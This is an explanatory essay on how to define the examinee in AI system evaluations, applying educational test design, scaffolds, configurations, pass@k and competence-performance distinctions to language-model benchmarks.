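# Choosing the examinee in evaluations of AI systems

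## What a competency model is and whom it describes

In an evaluation of an AI system, as in a school examination, someone sets tasks, someone marks the answers, and the resulting score should describe whoever took the test. With AI systems, it is often unclear who that was. Suppose a language model solves 40 of 100 programming problems when it has to answer immediately, and 65 when the software around it lets it run its code and fix the errors. Its *weights*, the numerical parameters that training produced, are the same both times, so the 65 could be considered the score of the model or of the model and software together.

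Designers of educational tests try to settle what they will claim about people before they write any questions. The *competency model* is the part of a test design that specifies which knowledge, skills or abilities the designers will make claims about. A *claim* is a single statement about what the examinee knows or can do, such as "this pupil can solve quadratic equations". The *examinee* is the entity that the claim is about, defined by listing every component that counts as part of it. Nobody needs such a list for a pupil, but for the programming model it determines whether the right number is 40 or 65, or whether both are right but measure different things.

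### Evidence-centered design

Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed evidence-centered design at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, in the late 1990s. Shute's *The Essence of ECD* gives a short history and a plain account of the method, which treats a test as an argument. The premises are what students said, did or made in a few particular situations, and the conclusion is a claim about what they know or can do more generally. Three linked models connect the premises to the conclusion.

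The competency model is the set of variables that the designer wants to talk about. Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues (2003), in *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment*, call it the student model. Shute uses "student model" only for a competency model filled in with current beliefs about a particular learner. The number of variables a competency model needs depends on its purpose. One can be enough for a pass/fail test, but a tutoring program needs many because it has to find out which part of the skill the learner is missing.

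The evidence model sets out which behaviours would count for or against the claim. Its scoring part turns an answer or essay into marks, and its statistical part uses those marks to update the estimate of the variables. The task model describes the situations that should bring out those behaviours: the materials, the instructions, the available tools and help, and the form of the answer.

*Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) illustrates the chain from claim to task with BioKIDS, a school science project. The claim is that a pupil can build a scientific explanation from evidence. The evidence for this claim is an explanation whose conclusion fits the data and is supported by relevant observations, with few irrelevant ones. In one of the hardest tasks, disease has killed all the small fish in a pond, and the pupil must write the explanation.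 An easier task supplies a biologist's observations of some birds and offers answers to choose from.

The BioKIDS designers list the amount of prompting among the features they can vary. They note that a good answer given with little prompting is evidence that the pupil can build an explanation alone, while one given with a lot of prompting is evidence that the pupil can do so once someone has supplied the format. Two pupils who get full marks on different versions should therefore be described differently.

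### Ability as a number

The variables in a competency model are *latent*, meaning that designers infer them from answers and can't observe them directly. The simplest competency model has a single latent ability, written as θ (theta). Mislevy and colleagues take their standard example from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate schools, where one θ represents a candidate's proficiency on the verbal questions. The estimate of θ is vague before the first question, and each answer updates it.

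Getting from answers to θ takes a rule that connects them. One of the simplest is the Rasch model, which bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = σ(θ − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale as θ. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An examinee with θ = 1 who attempts a task with b = 0 has a σ(1), or about 73%, chance of success. The chance is 50% on a task with b = 1 and about 27% on a task with b = 2.

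The formula applies unchanged to machines. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses "subject" for both human learners and AI systems. It treats tests of either as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each task, and a right or wrong answer in each cell. It also reports that scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) shift with the prompt format and the evaluation protocol. Whoever builds the table therefore has to decide what counts as a subject.

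The formula does not help with that decision, because it uses only the difference θ − b. Suppose a model succeeds on 27% of tasks with b = 1, which puts it at θ = 0, and a tool for running code raises its success rate to 50%. An evaluator can treat the model plus the tool as a more able examinee, with θ = 1, facing the same tasks. Or the evaluator can keep the examinee at θ = 0 and say that the tool has made the tasks easier, with b = 0. If the tool raises θ − b by the same amount on every task, the two descriptions predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of test data can separate them, and the evaluator decides what the examinee is by choosing one.

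Mislevy (2024), in *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment*, argues that θ belongs to the analyst's model, as an outsider's summary of regularities in how students behave. He denies that it is a well-defined attribute inside the student. But someone must specify whose behaviour is being summarised. When the examinee is a pupil, the answer is so obvious that test designers rarely state it.

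### Targeted and additional knowledge

Almost no task requires only the skill it is meant to test. A math word problem also requires reading, and a test on a computer requires some familiarity with the interface. Mislevy and Haertel distinguish the "focal" knowledge, skills and abilities, which the claim is about, from the "additional" ones that the task also requires.

Examinees can fail a task because they lack the additional knowledge it requires, even if they have the competency being tested. Mislevy gives the example of SimCityEDU, a game-based test in which pupils try to cut a city's pollution while keeping its electricity and commerce going. A pupil who reasons well about systems elsewhere may fail because the interface is unfamiliar or because he missed a piece of information. Test specialists call the resulting differences in scores *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning variation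 caused by something other than what the test targets.

Whether a skill is targeted or additional depends on what the test is meant to measure. Reading is the target of a reading test but an additional demand in a mathematics test. Designers therefore have to decide which skills to target. Mislevy and Haertel say designers can include an additional demand on purpose, avoid it, or let students get around it through choices and accommodations.

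The decision is harder when the skill is closely tied to the tool. Mislevy and colleagues describe MashpeeQuest, an online task for evaluating a web-based teaching program called AmericaQuest. Students weigh evidence from websites about whether the Mashpee Wampanoag, a Native American people in Massachusetts, should win legal recognition as a tribe. The designers counted knowing one's way around the web environment as part of the skill, which they defined as analysing information in that environment. They expected the skill to carry over to other subject matter but did not claim that it would carry over to other technologies.

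Because of that choice, students who had never used AmericaQuest could not sensibly take the test. It could show that the program's own students were able to use what they had practised (an "existence proof", in Mislevy and colleagues' terms), but it could not compare them with anyone else, or with themselves before the course (a "horse race"). For those comparisons, the evaluators needed other measures that did not depend on AmericaQuest. Similarly, if evaluators define an AI system's skill as skill with one particular set of tools, their claim may come closer to real use, but fewer other systems can fairly take the test.

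Shute uses tennis to show how test conditions affect results. Rafael Nadal did better on clay than on grass or hard courts, so a test on grass alone would underrate his tennis and a test on clay alone might overrate it. She advises varying the conditions, which is good advice for a claim about tennis in general but irrelevant to a claim about clay-court tennis. Evaluators of AI can likewise hold prompts and tools fixed, average over them, or choose whichever ones give the best score.

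### When the person comes with equipment

In human testing, the examinee is usually one person, but examiners have long had to decide which aids that person may use. Those decisions affect what the score measures. Allowing calculators in a physics examination removes most of the effect of arithmetic skill on the score, and an open-book examination depends much less on recall. Large print reduces the demand on eyesight, which a mathematics test is not meant to measure. Software that reads the text aloud would also suit that test, but it would invalidate a test of reading. A team examination departs furthest from testing one person alone, because its score describes several people and how well they work together.

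In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) distinguishes the *person-solo*, the individual without resources, from the *person-plus*, the individual together with the surroundings he or she thinks with. His example is a student of medieval history with a well-organised notebook. Perkins proposes that the student and the notebook form a system that has learned something, and that some of the learning is in the notebook, whereas most theories of learning would count only what is in the student's head. In his view, it matters how readily the system can get at the knowledge, not whether the knowledge is inside the head or outside it. He extends the idea to teams, or "people-plus", such as a group of engineers with their drawings, tables and design software.

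He grants that a notebook and a memorised set of facts are not exactly equivalent, and that schools have some reason to care about the person-solo. But he thinks they overdo it. Pupils study with books and encyclopedias around them, then sit examinations with almost nothing except pencil and paper, under conditions unlike those of most of the work they will do later.

Perkins also argues that people do not necessarily take full advantage of a support as soon as they have it within reach. He calls the belief that they do the "fingertip effect"; if it were true, the person-plus would be easy to test. Studies found that students with word processors mostly corrected spelling and small points of style, and enjoyed the neat printouts, while experienced writers used them to restructure whole texts. Giving every examinee the same equipment therefore does not put them on an equal footing, because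 their skill with it varies. A designer still has to say whether that skill is targeted or additional.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person later works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* compares the first to playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks. The second would be a better sense of rhythm without the metronome. A test with the tool present can establish only the first kind of effect. The programming model's score of 65 is an effect with its software. If the model's weights do not change during the test, it retains nothing from using the software, and its score without the software should return to about 40.

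The newest version of the calculator question is whether students may use AI. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a student's access to generative AI as a feature that the test designer sets according to the claim. If the claim is about using AI well within a discipline, the test should require it. If the claim is about the discipline itself, the designer asks whether AI help would break the link between the answer and the student's own ability. If it would not, students may use AI for peripheral jobs such as recalling the name of a formula. If it would, the designer first looks for a task in which the exchange with the AI shows more of the student's reasoning, then tries limiting what the AI may do, and bans AI only if neither works.

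Gao and colleagues take their example of required AI from an introductory university physics course. Students had to work with an AI system to draw the forces on a remora, a fish that clings to sharks by suction. One rubric scores how much physics the student contributed to the exchange, from 0 to 4, and the other scores how well the student judged the AI's output, from 0 to 3, rather than simply rewarding a correct diagram. The student and the AI therefore do the task together, but the scores describe only the student. This is possible because the AI consistently missed at least one thing that the experts had identified, which left visible room for the student's own contribution. The design thus depends on the AI's weakness, and Gao and colleagues accept that the right setting may change as AI improves.

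### An examinee made of parts

Unlike a student with a notebook, an AI system has no natural core that can take a test unaided, because a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running them means adding other parts. A *token* is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions and any worked examples. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that manages what it reads, gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions; some authors call it a harness. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the best performance a trained model can give, for instance by trying better prompts or repairing a faulty tool. A *system* is a particular model combined with a particular scaffold. A *configuration* is one full setting of everything besides the weights,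 including the number of attempts and the number of tokens the model may use on a task.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, applies evidence-centered design to benchmarks for language models. It divides the work into five modules. The capability module serves as the competency model. The content module supplies a pool of test items, the assembly module selects from the pool, and the evidence module covers scoring. The *adaptation* module covers how evaluators get a model to take the test: what prompt they write, how many worked examples they put in it, and whether they *fine-tune* the model, that is, train it further on examples.

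Adaptation has a precedent in school testing, where designers specify how a question is presented to the student, including the font size and the teacher's instructions. Unlike a larger font, which doesn't change the student, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a step that the framework classes as a test condition can change what some evaluators would call the examinee.

Liu and colleagues want the adaptation to suit every model under test and disadvantage none. They worry particularly about prompts, because some models respond badly to certain formats, and a low score may then reflect trouble with the format and be weak evidence of the capability. Familiarity with the prompt format is additional knowledge, as is familiarity with the interface in SimCityEDU.

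Liu and colleagues applied the framework to three benchmarks. Two of them, BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions from real users) and SuperGLUE (a collection of eight language-understanding datasets), do not specify whether or how to adapt a model. People who use these benchmarks choose for themselves, which makes their scores hard to compare, and Liu and colleagues ask them at least to report what they did. The third, HELM, a broad benchmark that drew on 15 datasets when it first appeared, prescribes a method. It puts five worked examples in the prompt, and for a given dataset it uses the same examples and instructions for every question and every model. This removes one source of confusion, but the common prompt may not suit all the models equally well.

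Liu and colleagues also ask benchmark designers to name the intended "objects of evaluation", which they liken to test-takers, before turning to any of the framework's modules. This choice affects how to read the adaptation module. A company that will ship a model with one fixed prompt can reasonably count that prompt as part of the examinee, and need not care how the model performs with other formats. A research group that wants to know what the weights can do would count the same prompt as a condition of the test, and treat a badly chosen one as a source of error.

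## One set of weights, many possible examinees

Weights cannot take a test alone, so each choice of the parts around them gives a different possible examinee. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the choice of "subject" the key design decision in a table of results. In knowledge benchmarks, each row usually represents one language model. In benchmarks of *agents*, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, each row represents a model paired with a scaffold, because the scaffold contributes a good deal to success. The same weights may therefore appear in several rows of one table.

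### What goes into a configuration

Call the weights w and the configuration c. An evaluator can change any of these components of c without touching the weights:

| Component | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks each token (its *temperature*, for example) |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers, if it offers this setting |
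| Prompt and answer format | The instructions, any worked examples, and the form the answer must take |
| Scaffold and tools | The software around the model, and whether it can run code or browse the web |
| Inference budget | How many tokens, turns or minutes the model may spend on a task |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and which of them count |
| Feedback | What the model finds out along the way, such as error messages or test results |
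| Safeguards | Whether the developer's protections against harmful use stay on |

Papers differ on whether the scorer belongs on this list. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, says that a leaderboard row describes an "agent configuration", which includes the model, the scaffold, the budget and the verifier that decides whether the agent succeeded. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, keep the scorer separate, writing a score as S(m, c, j) for model m under scaffold c with scorer j.

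Keeping it apart makes more sense for defining an examinee, because the scorer belongs to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring all models' answers in the same way even if the prompts and settings differ between models. If the tasks and scorer stay the same, the score depends on two things:

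s(w, c)

The same weights and configuration can give different answers on different runs. This happens even at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider groups requests. So s(w, c) is best read as the average over many runs, which a single run only estimates.

### Fixed, averaged over, maximised over

An evaluator can treat the configuration in three ways:

- *Fixed*: choose one configuration, c₀, and report s(w, c₀).
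- *Averaged over*: report the mean of s(w, c) across a stated set of configurations.
- *Maximised over*: report the highest s(w, c) that the evaluator can reach within a stated effort.

This threefold division organises what evaluators already do, but it is not a standard taxonomy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science contrasts holding prompts and settings constant with trying to get a model's best performance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses averaging, with a variance decomposition to separate differences between models that persist across scaffolds from the effects of the scaffolds themselves.

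Most leaderboards fix the configuration c₀, which makes it part of the examinee. Zhang and colleagues object that people then read s(w, c₀) as a property of w alone. In their example, ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Two frontier models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also flawed, since it checked the form of the submission but not its content. But when they switched to a correct scorer and kept the scaffold, the models still tied. Huang wants claims about the model alone to have extra support from the evaluation's design, such as testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models.

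Averaging needs a stated set of configurations. Hardy and colleagues aim to generalise their results only to new scaffolds that resemble those on the leaderboard they analysed. An average over a few research scaffolds would be weak evidence about a commercial scaffold that works very differently.

Evaluators who look for the best configuration need to state how much effort they spent, because the possible configurations are endless and a week of work on prompts may find a better one than an afternoon. Picking the best of many results also favours lucky ones. The Network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of test items and report the score on another set that they did not look at while tuning. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

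Elicitation can also help evaluators who want to measure typical rather than maximum performance. They may still have to fix a prompt that the model misreads, and can then report the score under one realistic configuration.

### An example with two models

Suppose models A and B take the same test with a bare prompt, with a standard agent scaffold, and with an agent that specialists have tuned separately for each model. The scores below are invented, and we assume each comes from enough runs to make chance negligible.

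| | Bare prompt | Standard agent | Tuned agent | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 65 | 58.3 | 65 |
| Model B | 35 | 55 | 80 | 56.7 | 80 |

A leads by 15 points if the evaluator uses the bare prompt for both, and by 5 with the standard agent. A also leads by 1.7 points on average, but B leads by 15 if the evaluator compares maximum scores.

These results all come from the same six scores, which are correct by assumption, so none of them is a measurement error. They are answers to different questions. A company that will use the model in the standard agent should prefer A, while one that can pay for the tuning should prefer B. By contrast, ComtradeBench's original scorer was wrong to give a set of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score it gave the correct set.

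The average depends heavily on which configurations it includes and how they are weighted. Leaving out the bare prompt puts B ahead by 67.5 to 62.5, while leaving out the tuned agent instead puts A ahead by 55 to 45. If all three are included and the tuned agent gets half the weight, perhaps because half of the users have it, B leads by 62.5 to 60. An evaluator who reports only "the average across configurations" therefore hasn't specified what the score describes. The maximum also depends on which configurations the evaluator tries. An evaluator who stopped at the standard agent would report 60 for A and 55 for B.

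τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, comes with four scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between them changed the same model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also changed the models' ranking.

### Different treatments in one evaluation

The evaluator doesn't have to treat every component alike. Consider a company that wants a model to answer its customers' emails. It might fix the tools and safeguards, because it has already decided what the deployed system will have. It might average over sampling randomness, because it can't choose which of the possible replies a customer gets. And it might maximise over prompts, because it is free to write whichever prompt works best. If f stands for the fixed components, v for those it averages over and e for those it maximises over, the score is

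max over e in E of [ mean over v in V of s(w, f, v, e) ]

where V is the stated set for averaging and E contains whatever the evaluator can reach within the stated effort. A full definition of the examinee gives w and f and also says what V and E are, since a change to either set changes what the number describes.

The formula chooses one prompt and then uses it for every reply. If the company instead chose the best prompt for each email after seeing the results, the score would be the same or higher, but the company could not deploy that system unless it knew in advance which prompt suited each email.

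Repeated attempts raise the same issue. A common measure, pass@k, takes the best of k attempts on each task and then averages over tasks, so a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. A model with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 50% and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@4 of about 94%. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both. On tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Huang found that pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than pass@1 among comparable runs.

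Whether those extra points belong in the score depends on how the system will be used. A programmer with good automatic tests can keep whichever attempt passes, but a customer-service agent that has refunded the wrong order can't go back and choose a better attempt.

### High and low reasoning effort

Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, following the dataset they analyse, so gpt-5-high and gpt-5-minimal are two models in their results. Their 54 models can therefore include the same weights more than once, and some of the differences they attribute to models may be differences in effort.

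In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's *identity conditions*, such as its architecture, parameters and version, from its *operational context*, which includes temperature, tools and the inference budget. They don't mention reasoning effort, but it looks much more like part of the operational context. If so, an evaluator who tests a model at two reasoning effort settings has tested one system in two contexts.

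Two effort settings of the same model can count as one examinee or two, depending on the claim. If the claim is about the model at high effort, effort is fixed and each setting is a separate examinee. If the claim is about the best the weights can do at any available setting, there is one examinee, and the evaluator has to try the settings to find its best score, because the highest effort may not produce it.

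*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tested 27 configurations on 220 workplace tasks, counting each effort setting as a separate configuration. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked 12th at the High setting, with a score of 47.1%, and 23rd at Max, with 36.8%. Most of the gap came from 60 tasks that combine several skills and make up 60% of the score. The model passed 36 of them at High and 26 at Max. Sun ran each configuration only once, so part of the gap could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, scored slightly higher at Max (49.5%) than at High (48.3%).

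### Updates under an unchanged name

Suppose a developer retrains a model, changing its weights from w to w′, and keeps selling it under the old name. For a claim about the weights, the retrained model is a new examinee, and the old score is at best indirect evidence about it. A claim about the product can still hold after the change. A business that subscribes to whatever the developer currently offers under that name could average scores across successive versions, although it would need scores from more than one.

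Noticing that a model has changed is the harder problem. *Position* (2025), which questions whether language-model agents satisfy the usual criteria for being agents, says that identifying an agent requires both criteria for what the agent is and some means of telling whether a given system meets them. "The same weights" is a clear criterion, but outsiders usually can't check it when the developer keeps the weights private. Carro and colleagues accept that architecture and parameters are often unavailable and ask evaluators to report attributes such as the name and version where they can. That is sensible, but it doesn't help if the developer changes the model without changing its name or version.

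The model that users reach can also change without retraining. Providers sometimes *quantise* a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A quantised copy comes from the same training, but its weights are slightly different, so strictly it is a different w. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists quantisation among the conditions that can dominate a reported result, and recommends naming the exact *checkpoint*, the saved copy of the weights. The Network also warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

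*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests 12 models on Indian financial regulation and reports a second run of 11 of them with the same questions and scorer, but a different token budget, different logging and, for some models, a different provider. Ten models' scores rose or fell by at most 4.2 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score rose by 10.59 points, and the paper offers two possible explanations without endorsing either. Because the changes were made together, the results don't show how much the provider alone contributed. The twelfth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't be rerun because it was no longer reachable with a new access key.

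The Network suggests that evaluators run a few exploratory items first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy. This should catch a badly degraded copy, but a small update would be much harder to detect because its effect might be no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

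## The weights as examinee

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can check whether two copies are identical, so the weights are the easiest candidate examinee to identify. It is harder to say what they can do. For the programming model, neither 40 nor 65 is obviously the right measure of their ability.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the function that its architecture and parameters compute. The function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They treat everything else as a background condition: the *tokenizer*, which cuts text into tokens; the rule for picking a token from the scores; any hidden prompt; and any content filter. Carro and colleagues took their notion of operational context from this list.

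Harding and Sharadin admit that the model's boundary is largely a convention. They suggest counting a component as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all the model's evaluations.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long separated what someone can do from what they happen to do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, the usual reference, called the first competence and the second performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the gap with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. To avoid assuming that a language model "knows" anything, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

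Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines that approach human accuracy but fail in ways no human would. Some of these failures reflect a deep difference in underlying capacity and others are superficial, and the score alone doesn't show which are which.

One approach is to look inside the model. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) starts from the properties that should determine the right answer. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb's form depends on whether the subject is plural, and a descriptive phrase between the two would not change it. The researchers alter the model's internal representation of one property at a time and see whether its predictions respond as they should. The competence score, from 0 to 1, is the average agreement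 between the model's predictions and those of a causal diagram of the task. The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small and much-studied language models, on 14 tasks about relations between words.

Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to examining the weights themselves. But the researchers need to know in advance which properties ought to matter. That is feasible for verb endings but much harder for debugging a large program.

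Finding the relevant information inside a model is also not enough to show that the model has an ability. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who lines up its compass rose with a real compass will find their way, but someone who holds the same map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A representation can therefore produce consistent success or consistent failure, depending on the procedure that uses it.

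### What "trying" means for a network

A simple account of ability is that a model can do something if it does so reliably in some configuration. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners hold roughly this view. Requiring reliability rules out luck. A program that picks tokens at random could in principle write a correct proof, but it has no real mathematical ability. However, the simple account still counts some coincidences as ability. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without doing the addition.

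Their own account adapts an old idea from philosophy, that a person has an ability if she would succeed were she to try. On this view, a model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed at X across questions when the best explanation of those outputs is that they are directed at doing X.

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying", which doesn't require a will or an intention. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model with the "output 57" prompt would still answer 57 after the numbers changed, so its answer doesn't count as an attempt at addition.

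An evaluator who follows this account runs many questions in several configurations and discards the outputs that aren't attempts. The evaluator then looks for a configuration c in which this probability is high:

P(success | attempt, w, c)

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its ordinary score is 38%, but its success rate on the questions it attempts is 95%. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing broad conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, so the 95% would be weak evidence of broader ability if the 40 questions were all of one easy type.

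The distinction applies to safety training. Developers use human ratings to train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do the harmful thing. Its success rate when it does try may hardly change. Similarly, a perfect content filter would stop a product from showing users hate speech, but the model behind the filter could still write it.

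The account has several problems. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems more natural to say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest a repair from the philosophical literature, which requires that the ability be exercised through some action practically available to the model. They measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are, so it is a matter of degree.

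They also point out that the behavioural test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also can't distinguish between two processes that give the same outputs in all conditions.

Incompetence can also look like not trying. If a model is bad at long multiplication, its wrong answers may vary with the wording of the question. The test would then class them as non-attempts and discard them, leaving mostly correct answers. Evaluators who use this method should therefore report how many outputs they discarded and the score with those outputs included.

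### Failures that come from other demands

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers doubt a model's successes more readily than its failures. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always shows that the model lacks it. The failure may instead come from an *auxiliary task demand*, something the test requires that is unrelated to that competence. In educational testing this is called "additional" knowledge, but a model may fail because of a demand too small for a human to notice.

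One of their examples is about making a verb agree with a distant subject when one clause is nested inside another. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on the difficult cases. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, whereas the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

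A second example is more contentious. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models match or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code.

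Millière and Rathkopf think the need to count could explain the drop. That is plausible, but finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of what the puzzle tests. The model should have a code tool if the claim is about analogy in general, since counting is then an extra demand, but if the claim is about solving such puzzles unaided, the model's failure is relevant evidence.

Almost any failure could be explained away like this, so the explanation needs a test. Lampinen's explanation is convincing because he removed the suspected obstacle and the failure went away. Removing the obstacle isn't always possible from outside the model, and Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside it the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused the failure.

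Sometimes the obstacle is in the weights themselves. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new problems, because memorised answers interfered until later training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf would say the competence was already there. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the network lacks the ability if no configuration makes it succeed reliably. This seems the better conclusion for an evaluation of the weights, since the weights also store the memorised answers that interfere.

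### Two ways to question a base model

A *base model* is a language model trained to predict the next token in a large body of text but not to follow instructions. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. A wrong or useless reply is therefore weak evidence about what the weights can do.

Evaluators can get around this by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate answers. The log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum over its tokens:

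log P(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 0.20 and "have" a probability of 0.02 after "every child" (invented numbers). If the remaining words are about equally likely in both cases, "every child has studied" is about ten times as probable as "every child have studied". The evaluator marks the item correct by comparing these probabilities, without asking the model a question.

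Hu and Frank (2024), whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, compared this direct method with asking the model in words. They showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and told it to respond with 1 or 2. They looked at both the reply and the probabilities of "1" and "2", so both methods could use probabilities. The methods differed in the task, because the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly and attach that judgement to a number. The two methods gave different results across model sizes and datasets, and the direct method often gave better ones.

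Hu and Frank concluded that such demands mask the abilities of smaller language models in particular, so the gap may be narrower in today's large models. Either way, direct comparison is better evidence that the weights distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but asking the model is more useful to a company building a grammar tutor, which needs a model that can answer the question.

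Reading probabilities also has a narrow range of use. The evaluator must supply the candidates and match them closely, because a longer sentence or one with rarer words tends to get a lower probability regardless of its grammar. The method can't show whether a model would come up with a proof by itself.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models usually score much better in mathematics and programming afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model's ordinary score greatly understates what its weights can do.

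Much of the evidence comes from pass@k at large values of k. If each attempt on a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, p is unknown, so evaluators usually draw n ≥ k attempts, count the m correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

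Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 of them and no chance of solving the other 20.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Trained model | 40% | 80% | 80% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model solves more of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

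Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to versions trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same prompt without worked examples, the same sampling settings and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

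With so many attempts, a model might reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of attempts at these hardest problems had succeeded. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. In AIME24, a harder set of competition problems, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 that the researchers could judge clearly.

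They also checked the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and these looked like the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from only two problems. The result was different for *distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well above its base model along the whole curve, which suggests that it had learned something new.

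Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already reach. They leave open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually overtake its base model. Their results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they can't answer that question for today's largest models.

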